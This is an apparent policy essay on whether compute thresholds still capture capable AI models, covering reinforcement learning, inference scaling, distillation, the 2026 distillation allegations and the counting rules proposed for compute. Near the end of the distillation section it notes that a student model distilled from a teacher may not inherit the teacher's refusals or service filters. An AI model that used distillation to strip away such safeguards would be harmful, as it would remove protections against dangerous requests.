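If a few hundred thousand dollars of reinforcement learning could replace a large pretraining run, thresholds on training compute would not stay useful for long. Whether it can depends partly on whether reinforcement learning teaches the model new skills or mainly makes it use skills it already acquired in pretraining.

The training loop gives a reason to think that pretraining sets the limits, because the model can learn only from questions it sometimes answers correctly. If it succeeds once in 100 attempts, about 15 percent of groups of 16 attempts will contain a right answer. If it succeeds once in 10,000, only about one group in 600 will, and nearly all the compute used on that question is wasted. V3 averaged 15.6 percent on the AIME before this training, so it had plenty of successes to build on.

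R1's scores also rose much more on tests of reasoning than on tests of factual knowledge, since rewarding a model for correct mathematics does not teach it facts it never saw. On the AIME, the finished V3 scored 39.2 percent and R1 scored 79.8, slightly above o1's 79.2. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, V3 scored 24.9 percent and R1 scored 30.1, well below o1's 47.0.

Epoch AI reached a similar view by comparing OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o, the model it thinks OpenAI probably started from. GPT-4o scored 48 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and o1 scored 77 percent. Epoch AI guessed that the extra training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and thought that using the same amount for more pretraining would have made almost no difference. But it stressed that these gains depend on having a strong pretrained model. Some of the improvement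 also came from letting o1 reason for longer.

The best evidence that reinforcement learning can create ability comes from outside language models. AlphaGo Zero, a system that Google DeepMind built to play the board game Go, began with random parameters and saw no human games. It played against itself, searching through possible moves to play better than its network could alone, and then trained the network to imitate the result of the search. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, recounts that within 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days it had a rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the earlier version. Even without search it reached 3,055, the level of a professional player.

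AlphaGo Zero had no pretraining, so it must have learned everything from its own games. But Go is an unusually favourable case, since the rules are exact and every game produces a winner. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, thinks a similar cycle might work for language models but might also stall early. In October 2025 he pointed out that no company had yet made one work.

For a model like R1, the two explanations also become harder to separate as training goes on. Once the model reliably solves moderately hard problems, it may start to solve harder ones occasionally and learn from those successes. A direct test would be to give the original V3 thousands of attempts at every problem R1-Zero can solve. If V3 solved them at least occasionally, the training mainly made it more reliable. DeepSeek's results fit that explanation better than the idea that R1 learned mostly new skills. Reliability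 still matters a great deal to a regulator, because a model that gives the right instructions once in 50 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right.

R1 still depended on a large training run, V3's pretraining, which accounted for about 90 percent of the chip-hours. Other developers can skip that run because DeepSeek published both models' parameters. Anyone can download the pretrained V3 and add reinforcement learning for a few hundred thousand dollars, or train a small model on R1's answers for less. If a rule counts only the compute a developer uses itself, such projects stay far below any existing threshold.

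### The growing bill for reinforcement learning

R1's reinforcement learning used little compute partly because the technique was new. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, far faster than pretraining compute. Tenfold every four months is a thousandfold a year, a rate no company can sustain for long. Once reinforcement learning takes up half of a training budget, further growth has to come mostly from a larger budget.

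xAI seems to have reached that point in mid-2025. According to Ord, it reportedly spent about as much compute on reinforcement learning for its model Grok 4 as on pretraining, and the post-training came to around 10^26 FLOP, enough to cross California's threshold by itself. This also undermines Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pretraining, which assumed that fine-tuning adds very little.

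Ord did not think that Grok 4 had gained much from all this compute, although he called the evidence inconclusive. He thought one possible reason was that reinforcement learning is extremely inefficient for frontier models. Checking whether an answer is right or wrong yields at most one bit of information, and the mathematics solutions in R1's fine-tuning data average about 6,100 tokens. In pretraining, by contrast, the model gets a correction at every token. Longer tasks make the problem worse, because an AI agent that works for hours may write millions of tokens before a program checks the result.

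Reinforcement learning provides little information, yet R1-Zero improved greatly with 4 percent of the chip-hours used to train V3, so that information must be unusually useful, at least at first. Later gains most likely require much more compute than the early ones. If so, reinforcement learning will keep favouring developers with a lot of compute, and a compute count that includes post-training will still identify the largest training efforts.

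### DeepSeek's models in 2026

DeepSeek has since replaced both V3 and R1. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) give enough detail to estimate the pretraining compute of their successors.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| V4-Flash (April 2026) | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
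| V4-Pro (April 2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| V4.1-Flash (September 2026) | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion parameters per token to process input and 16 billion to generate output. The estimate assumes that training uses all 16 billion.

V4-Pro's pretraining falls 3 percent short of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If its post-training took the same share of compute as R1's, the total exceeds the threshold. The share may well be higher. *DeepSeek V4*, an unsigned online summary, puts post-training for the preceding model, V3.2, at more than 10 percent of the pretraining cost, although this is weak evidence. The 6 × N × D formula is also an approximation and can easily be wrong by more than 3 percent. An outsider therefore can't tell from these figures whether V4-Pro exceeds the threshold.

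DeepSeek judged that V4-Pro's reasoning trailed the best closed models by about three to six months. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued in Homeland Security News Wire's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* that V4 was not competitive with the leading American models. He cited estimates of a seven-month American lead and concluded that US chip export controls were working.

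Five months later, V4.1-Flash scored higher than V4-Pro on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with less than half the pretraining compute, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats the 1.6T Pro model* (2026) reported. DeepSeek (2026) credited new pretraining methods and larger-scale reinforcement learning. According to the technical report, the post-training used no new algorithm, only more data, tasks and attempts. DeepSeek reported that the model matches closed frontier models on the vast majority of benchmarks but still trails them on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge.

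Outside tests mostly show that the gap has become small. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which V4.1-Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. The analysis found that the Chinese models' deficit had shrunk from 15 percent early in the year to 3 percent. In DeepSeek's own tests, an October update scored 77 on a software benchmark, against 74 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 73 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils faster, cheaper AI model, with improved performance*. DeepSeek attributed the improvement to further reinforcement learning, which a count of pretraining compute would not include.

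If David Sacks is right that the leading models take about 10^27 FLOP, V4.1-Flash came within 3 percent of the top LiveBench score with less than a hundredth of the compute. This is strong evidence that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP is too high for the abilities LiveBench measures, but weaker evidence about the most advanced abilities. Small differences in score near the top of a test can hide larger differences in ability, and American companies have released stronger models since. DeepSeek also designed the new architecture to scale to larger models and is preparing a V4.1-Pro, so it evidently still expects larger models to perform better.

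### Longer reasoning in place of more training

A finished model can also improve its answers by using more inference compute. It can reason for longer, or it can make many attempts and choose among them, as R1-Zero did when the most common of 16 answers raised its AIME score by almost nine points. Ord cites research on how this trades off against pretraining. A tenfold increase in inference improves results about as much as a three- to tenfold increase in pretraining compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, an earlier version of his paper, turns this into a rule of thumb:

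log₁₀(effective compute) = log₁₀(training compute) + 0.7 × log₁₀(k)

where k is the factor by which inference compute rises above its usual level. With 10^24 FLOP of training and 10,000 times the usual inference, the result is 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. The model would perform roughly like one trained with 10^27 FLOP, although its training compute is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's.

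DeepSeek's V4-Flash took about a quarter of V4-Pro's pretraining compute, but it achieved comparable results on reasoning tasks with a larger thinking budget. By the rule of thumb, closing a fourfold gap in training compute takes about seven times as much inference compute. V4-Flash still fell short of V4-Pro on knowledge tests and the most difficult agent tasks, so the extra thinking replaced only part of what the larger training run had provided.

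The gains from more inference compute level off, often after an increase of a few orders of magnitude, but companies have been raising this limit. Ord notes that OpenAI's o3 could make use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

The cost of longer reasoning is a serious obstacle when many people use a model, but much less of one when someone needs only a few answers. Output from DeepSeek's October model costs $0.59 per million tokens at off-peak times, so a 6,000-token answer costs about a third of a cent. An answer with 10,000 times as many tokens would cost about $35. A company serving a million such answers a day would pay $35 million a day, but someone with a single dangerous question could easily afford it. Ord likewise expects inference scaling to make stolen or published models less attractive for large-scale use, but warns that more models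 could become good enough for someone who wants help with a chemical or biological weapon.

Whether the $35 buys anything useful depends on the task. V4.1-Flash can handle at most a million tokens at once, so 60 million tokens have to be spread over at least 60 separate attempts, and a person or program must then pick out the good ones. A program can test whether code breaks into a computer system, but not whether a recipe for a pathogen works; testing that may require a laboratory. Ord likewise expects extra inference to help most where solutions can be objectively verified. The loophole is therefore probably more serious for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

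Serving many users still requires large clusters. DeepSeek invited customers to discuss deployments of V4.1-Flash on 2,000 chips, almost as many as it used to train V3. If each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks, so whoever owns the most chips still has a large advantage. But the chips used for inference don't all have to be in one place. Ord expects this to weaken the monitoring of data centres, identity checks on cloud customers and export controls on chips.

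Ord became less critical of training-compute thresholds during 2025. He warned in the earlier version of his paper that inference scaling could derail governance through training compute, but concludes in the October version that it complicates such governance. He now argues that regulators need not abandon thresholds, because models with large training runs also benefit from longer reasoning, and the most capable systems will probably still use the most compute. This is reasonable if the aim is to find the strongest models, but it does not help a regulator who wants to catch every model above a fixed level of danger.

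### Adapting the rules

Epoch AI argues that regularly lowering the threshold would be enough if better pretraining were the only change. Reinforcement learning, distillation and the use of models to produce training data complicate this, because a single compute total counts every operation equally, while an operation used for one of these methods may add far more capability than an operation used for another. Researchers don't yet know how the methods compare.

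Ord suggests a two-level threshold that would cover every model with more than 10^26 FLOP of pretraining, and models above a lower level, such as 10^24, if their developers have trained them to benefit from long reasoning. This would have covered R1. But such training has become routine, so the rule would soon apply to most new language models above the lower level. Runs of 10^24 FLOP cost only about $2 million, so it would cover many of the small developers that thresholds are supposed to exempt. Ord himself worries about losing a clear boundary.

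Ord also recommends that regulators test models with a generous inference budget, because a quick test without reasoning would understate what users can get from them. Tests at release are not enough if a company improves its best model internally for months beforehand. He therefore sees great value in requiring companies to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them.

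Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expected progress to come from more companies and a wider range of methods as pretraining reached its limits. He proposed more transparency, and monitoring of data, inference compute and new algorithms alongside training compute. He reasoned partly that good training text was running out. Leading models then used around 15 trillion tokens, but DeepSeek has since trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens of text and images, so pretraining had more room to grow than he thought. His proposals still make sense even if pretraining keeps growing, as long as a substantial part of progress comes from elsewhere, as it did with R1.

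*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) proposes keeping thresholds as a first screen and adding controls on inference. Of the 20 mechanisms Ansari reviews for monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of models, 15 rely on technology that commercial providers already run. They work best when the provider cooperates, and he found none that would be adequate against a capable state. They are also much less effective when people run a model on their own hardware, as anyone with enough chips can do with V3, R1 and V4.1-Flash.

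## Training on another model's output

Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models, known as synthetic data. In one form of this, called distillation, a "student" model learns from a stronger "teacher". In January 2025 a team of mostly Stanford researchers used 1,000 examples of a Google model's reasoning to train an ordinary Alibaba model to solve mathematics problems well. The training took seven chip-hours. Some people take such results as proof that very large training runs are unnecessary. Such results also make it harder to decide what computation a compute threshold should count, because the student's own training is a tiny part of the computation that produced its abilities.

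### Three kinds of synthetic data

Developers now usually distil a model by sending it questions, collecting its answers and training a second model, the student, to predict those answers token by token. This saves compute because the student doesn't have to find the solutions itself, and because it gets feedback on every token rather than the single score per attempt used in reinforcement learning.

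Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, describes the limits of distillation in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Some teachers' outputs unexpectedly make a student worse. Distillation also can't replace large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the student has to learn from its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the compute, though a teacher can still help by writing tasks or scoring answers.

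A model can also learn from its own output if a checker, which supplies the new information, picks out the good answers. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1 scores 79.8 percent on the 2024 AIME, or 90 percent if one right answer in 64 attempts is enough. A checker can therefore find correct solutions to some problems that the model usually gets wrong, and training on those solutions takes much less compute than more pretraining. The remaining tenth of the problems yield no correct answers to train on, and many tasks have no reliable checker.

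The third kind of synthetic data is human text that a model has rewritten, for example by turning a rambling web page into a clear explanation or a set of questions and answers. The student then uses less compute on clutter, and it can train on the same fact in several wordings instead of repeating the same page. Lambert considers most distillation benign work of this sort, in which developers use a lot of model output to get a few good training tokens. Rewriting stops helping once the student has learned what the source contains, because a rewrite can't reliably add facts that the author left out.

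One dataset can belong to more than one of these categories. For example, DeepSeek used R1's filtered answers both to fine-tune R1 and to train smaller models developed by other companies.

Repeatedly training models on model output can make them worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, trained the next model on text the first had written, and repeated the process. Each generation was worse than the last, and rare content disappeared first. To see why rare content is vulnerable, suppose a fact appears in one document in 1,000, and a model writes 1,000 new documents that each have the same chance of including it. There is a 37 percent chance that none of them does, in which case the next model has no way to learn the fact.

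Models degraded much less when the researchers kept a tenth of the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that errors stayed bounded when each generation's output was added to the human data instead of replacing it. Developers normally mix and filter their data, so collapse is a weak reason to expect distillation to stop working, though it is a better reason to doubt that models could keep improving by training on their own unfiltered output.

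### Seven chip-hours of training

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the Stanford-led experiment. The team collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and recorded the reasoning and answer that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking gave for each. It removed badly formatted examples and any question that either of two Alibaba models could answer. It then chose 1,000 of the remaining questions across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long reasoning.

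The student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours, which cost roughly $20 at $2.80 per chip-hour. The researchers also made the finished model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop and letting it continue.

The table compares s1 with the model it was fine-tuned from and with models from DeepSeek and OpenAI. MATH-500 is another set of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond tests science.

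| Model | Teacher examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1, made to reason longer | 1,000 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| Qwen 32B with reinforcement learning | none | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
| Qwen 32B distilled from R1 | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | not applicable | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
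| OpenAI o1-preview | not published | 44.6% | 85.5% | 73.3% |

After training, s1 answered 17 AIME problems correctly, up from 8, and nearly matched its teacher's score of 18 (60 percent), though the test has only 30 problems. The model beat o1-preview in mathematics but remained far behind it in science.

The choice of examples mattered. A model trained on 1,000 randomly chosen examples scored 36.7 percent on the AIME, compared with 50.0 percent for one trained on the selected set. Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 chip-hours and raised the score to 53.3 percent, but the AIME has so few problems that this small advantage over the selected set may be due to chance.

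Only 53.6 percent of the selected solutions were correct, so the student can't have gained mainly by memorising right answers. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that its pretraining data already contained a lot of reasoning, and that the 1,000 examples merely activated an existing ability. Their results fit this explanation, but they did not test it by repeating the experiment on a base model pretrained on little reasoning.

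The seven hours also exclude most of the work, which included generating 59,029 solutions with Gemini, testing two Alibaba models on the questions, and using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to grade the answers. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes an improved version, s1.1, for which the team later replaced the reasoning from Gemini, which Google controlled, with reasoning from R1, which anyone could download.

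### The small models distilled from R1

DeepSeek trained six student models on 800,000 examples generated with R1. Four started from Alibaba's Qwen models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and two from Meta's Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion. DeepSeek used only fine-tuning to train the students, without reinforcement learning.

The 32-billion-parameter student scored about seven points below R1 on the AIME. To test whether reinforcement learning alone could match distillation, DeepSeek also trained a Qwen base model of the same size with more than 10,000 steps of it. That model scored 47.0 percent on the AIME, compared with the student's 72.6, and did worse on every other test. DeepSeek concluded that distillation took less compute and worked better for small models.

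Distillation can teach a small model to work through competition problems without giving it the broad knowledge of a large one. DeepSeek's smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9 percent on the AIME, compared with 9.3 percent for GPT-4o. But it scored only 33.8 percent on GPQA Diamond, compared with GPT-4o's 49.9, and also did much worse than GPT-4o on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Among the Qwen students, scores on all these tests rose steadily with size.

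The training was cheap, though it cost more than s1's. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on 800,000 examples would take about 5,300 H100 hours, or $15,000, at the rate of the 394-hour run on 59,000 examples. DeepSeek spent roughly another $10,000 creating the fine-tuning data.

### Do these models make giant runs unnecessary?

Both experiments started from a model that someone else had pretrained. Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 family on up to 18 trillion tokens, which for 32 billion parameters comes to

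C ≈ 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

Fine-tuning s1 took seven H100 hours, or about 10^19 FLOP at the speed Meta achieved. Training its base model took roughly 350,000 times as much compute, not counting Gemini's training. For the largest Qwen model fine-tuned on R1's output, training the base model took 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, training R1 took 3.6 × 10^24, and the fine-tuning took less than 10^22, so well over 99 percent of the compute came from earlier training runs.

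These models thus show that a developer does not need to repeat a large run once others have made its results available, but they are poor evidence that large runs are unnecessary. DeepSeek wrote that going beyond the limits of human intelligence may still require more powerful base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

A threshold of 10^25 FLOP can miss a distilled model even when the earlier runs it depends on are counted. R1's student depended on a large earlier run, though not a giant one by 2026 standards. Its base and teacher together used 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP, so the whole chain falls below the EU's threshold.

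A newer student model can overtake an older teacher, since it may have a better base model, learn from several teachers, or go on to learn from its own attempts. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was at one time ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and credits much of this to distillation from Opus inside the company. Overtaking a teacher is still different from reaching the frontier without a large training run anywhere in the chain of models.

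### The distillation allegations of 2026

In 2026 the debate moved from research experiments to leading commercial models. On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI had made similar allegations about DeepSeek and other Chinese companies in a memo to a US congressional committee earlier that month, as Liu (2026) reported in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*

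Anthropic's later figures were much larger. In June it told two senators that operators linked to Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026), attributed campaigns to seven Chinese developers and gave counts for five.

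| Developer | Exchanges that Anthropic attributed to it | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The Alibaba case is the most significant for compute rules because Anthropic named the models involved, alleging that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. If this is true, distillation contributed to a major developer's main models and not just to small research projects.

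Lambert roughly estimated that the exchanges in the February campaigns contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion. At the same number of tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, which is substantial even compared with the 45 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to train V4.1-Flash. However, the total includes the questions as well as Claude's answers, and Alibaba may have discarded much of the material.

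The US government supported the companies' allegations. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six Chinese firms in a joint advisory and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the practice, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Later that month OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

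*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called the US claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including in the US. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The three firms accused in February had not responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story, and Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) wrote *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Their article quoted Tian Feng, who saw the allegations as an attempt to hold back China's progress. Tian is a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company that Anthropic later named among the seven developers.

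Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* raised another objection, that many people accuse the American companies of training their models on other people's work without permission. This is a serious complaint about fairness, but it has no bearing on whether the campaigns took place or how much they helped.

Anthropic could observe requests to its own service, and it described the accounts, timing and prompts in some detail. It had a less direct view of the training runs in China. It also competes with the accused companies and supports chip export controls, which it says the allegations justify. The evidence of large-scale collection is therefore stronger than the evidence about its effect.

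Writing in February, before the much larger counts appeared, Lambert did not consider distillation crucial to the Chinese developers' post-training and thought that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. In April, Helen Toner, then interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told senators that distillation's contribution was unclear from public information. In her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026), she judged distillation unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies could follow American ones so quickly. She explained that it can speed up or replace some phases of development but can't copy a whole model. The September figures make a larger contribution more plausible, but they count exchanges, not the capability or compute the students gained.

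Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up as American companies got better at blocking distillation (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Blocking can slow the next round of distillation, but it doesn't remove what a model has already learned. In October, Anthropic reported that new safeguards had cut the data available to distillers by 90 to 99 percent (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026). If that reduction lasts, the next generation of Chinese models will be a useful test of how much the earlier ones depended on distilling Claude.

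### A threshold after the teacher is available

Once a strong teacher model and a good base model are free to download, a compute threshold can't realistically cover the student models trained from them. Generating training data with R1 and training a 32-billion-parameter student on it costs about $25,000 and uses at most 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a twentieth of the compute used for GPT-3 in 2020. A threshold low enough to cover such projects would also cover thousands of harmless ones.

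The threshold can still cover the teacher if its training run was large enough, which gives a regulator some time to act before others can train on its outputs. That time ends if the developer publishes the parameters. If the developer sells access instead, it can watch for mass collection of outputs and limit what it reveals. But Lambert thinks preventing distillation completely is almost impossible while companies sell access to their best models, and Toner warned that strict measures would also block legitimate customers.

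The danger a student model poses depends on which capabilities it gains from its teacher. Anthropic reported, without publishing scores, that in its experiments distillation from a frontier model could help a student gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the training examples contained little about those subjects. This is plausible for tasks that depend mostly on general reasoning, but the weak science results of R1's smallest student suggest that knowledge depends heavily on the base model. A large student with broad pretraining is therefore a greater concern than a tiny one with a high mathematics score.

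The teacher's safeguards are also unlikely to pass to the student. A company may train the teacher to refuse dangerous requests and run separate filters on its service. A student trained only on the teacher's ordinary reasoning won't necessarily learn to refuse, and the company's filters don't cover it. Tests of the teacher with its public safeguards on would then understate what its students can do.

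### Whose compute should the law count?

Training compute indicates both what a model can do and how much money its developer has. When a model is distilled from a teacher model, much of its capability comes from the teacher's training, which is a reason to include the teacher's compute in its total. But including it would make a university group that downloaded the teacher for free look as well funded as a large company.

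Counting the compute behind all model-written training text is also impractical. DeepSeek reported that it did not deliberately include synthetic data in V3's pretraining, but that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. V3 may have learned from those models indirectly. Almost any developer that trains on recent web text will also have collected model-written pages, and none could calculate its share of the compute behind every one.

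The Frontier Model Forum, an association of major AI companies, published a narrow method for counting training compute in 2024. According to *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025), a developer counts only the training of the model itself from start to finish, leaving out abandoned versions and operations repeated to save memory. This is simple to audit and avoids disputes about general research, but the total omits compute used on a teacher model, which could be most of the compute the developer used.

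The European Commission's 2025 guidelines start from a broader definition in a recital of the AI Act, which includes computation for activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The computation used to generate a teacher's answers therefore counts. The recital does not mention the computation used earlier to train the teacher.

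Casper and colleagues propose the widest of these counts. They would count all the compute a developer uses on a project, including abandoned versions, the training of its own teacher model, and queries it buys from other companies. They would exempt models and datasets that others have released for free, because the compute behind them is often impossible to trace and everyone can already use them. A developer's own recent open release would still count, since otherwise it could publish a half-finished model and leave out the compute used to train it. Compute used only to reduce risks to society would not count, so that the rule does not discourage safety measures.

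A hypothetical example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a developer trains a student model with 20 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. A teacher model with 200 billion parameters, itself trained on 20 trillion tokens, generated 2.5 trillion of the student's tokens. Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, a third as many as training it.

- Training the student: 6 × (20 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP
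- Generating the data: 2 × (200 × 10^9) × (2.5 × 10^12) = 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP
- Training the teacher: 6 × (200 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The totals below leave out abandoned versions, which Casper and colleagues would add, and assume that the Commission does not count the teacher's training.

| Source of the teacher | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
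|---|---|---|---|
| The developer trained it | 2.4 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| Another company sells access to it | 2.4 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| Anyone can download it | 2.4 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 |

The same student exceeds 10^25 FLOP in only one of the nine cases. Counting the compute used to generate the data raises the total by about 40 percent, while counting the teacher's training raises it elevenfold. Most of the disagreement about synthetic data is therefore about whether to count the teacher's training.

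Casper and colleagues' rule reveals a developer's investment better than the other two, but it treats small distilled models awkwardly. A company that distils one large model into ten small ones would have to add the teacher's 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP to each, which would put even a tiny model for mobile phones over the EU's threshold. Such models are common. Toner mentions Gemini Flash, which Google distils from larger Gemini models to offer customers a faster and cheaper service. Casper and colleagues acknowledge the problem of closely related models and suggest that policymakers may prefer to regulate developers or whole model families.

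Some agreements between companies also make it hard to distinguish buying a model's answers from developing a model together. The Decoder relayed a report that Amazon has certain rights to distil Anthropic's models, similar to an arrangement between Apple and Google. Casper and colleagues treat formal partners as a single developer. In the hypothetical case, classifying such an agreement as a partnership instead of a purchase would raise the total from 3.4 × 10^24 to 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. A law that adopted their rule would therefore need a clear test for whether two companies are partners.

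If a law applies to large models as soon as developers train them, the regulator knows about the teacher and has less need to count its compute again for every student. The regulator is more likely to miss the teacher if duties begin only at release. Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, gives the example of a company that keeps a teacher trained with more than 10^25 FLOP out of the EU and markets only a smaller student there. He notes that the EU could still classify the student by its capabilities. Covering unreleased teachers would address this gap more directly than attributing their compute to every student, although a regulator may have no authority over a teacher in another country.

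The effect of leaving a teacher model out of a reported training cost varies from case to case. Casper and colleagues criticise DeepSeek for omitting V3's R1-series teacher from its reported cost. If that teacher's reasoning training cost about as much as R1's, which was $294,000 on top of an existing base model, the omission made little difference to V3's total. The difference would be large for a teacher that had its own large pretraining run.

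To make such cases visible, Casper and colleagues recommend itemised reports that show each part of a project and explain every estimate and exemption. They also recommend a separate threshold for cost, since a company that buys another model's answers may not know how much compute they took but does know what it paid. Both ideas would help with honest developers, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical way to check reported compute or to detect whether distillation has kept a model below a threshold.

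## Biological models: specialised capability at lower compute

Some AI models work only with biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences. They can predict what a mutation will do or propose a protein that has never existed in nature. Even the largest take far less compute to train than the leading language models, so a compute threshold meant for general-purpose models doesn't cover them. How much risk this leaves uncovered depends on how much these models would help someone who wants to do harm, which researchers still dispute.

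### What Evo 2 and ESM3 model

Evo 2, from the nonprofit Arc Institute and its partners, is a language model for DNA. It learns to predict the next letter of a genome instead of the next word. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, report that it can judge whether a mutation is likely to cause disease and can write DNA sequences as long as a simple bacterium's genome. The largest version has 40.3 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion letters, so

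C ≈ 6 × (40.3 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is also the developers' figure.

EvolutionaryScale released ESM3, a model of proteins, in 2024. According to Biohub's *ESM3*, training hides parts of a protein's sequence, structure and function, and the model learns to fill them in. Its developers used it to design a fluorescent protein whose sequence is only 58 percent similar to the closest one found in nature. According to *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (2024), the largest version has 98 billion parameters and took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 771 billion distinct tokens. A single pass through those tokens would take about 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, so the developers presumably went through the data more than twice.

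The table compares both with Evo 2's predecessor, Evo 1, and with xTrimo, a 100-billion-parameter protein model. Brixi and colleagues give all the figures except the one for the smaller Evo 2, which is calculated from its 7 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion training tokens.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 1 | 1.26 × 10^22 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
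| Evo 2, 7 billion parameters | about 1.0 × 10^23 | 1% | 0.1% |
| xTrimo | 6.0 × 10^23 | 6% | 0.6% |
| ESM3, 98 billion parameters | 1.07 × 10^24 | 11% | 1.1% |
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | 2.25 × 10^24 | 23% | 2.3% |

At $2.80 per chip-hour and the speed Meta achieved, renting chips for the largest Evo 2 run would cost about $4.4 million.

### The separate line of 10^23 FLOP

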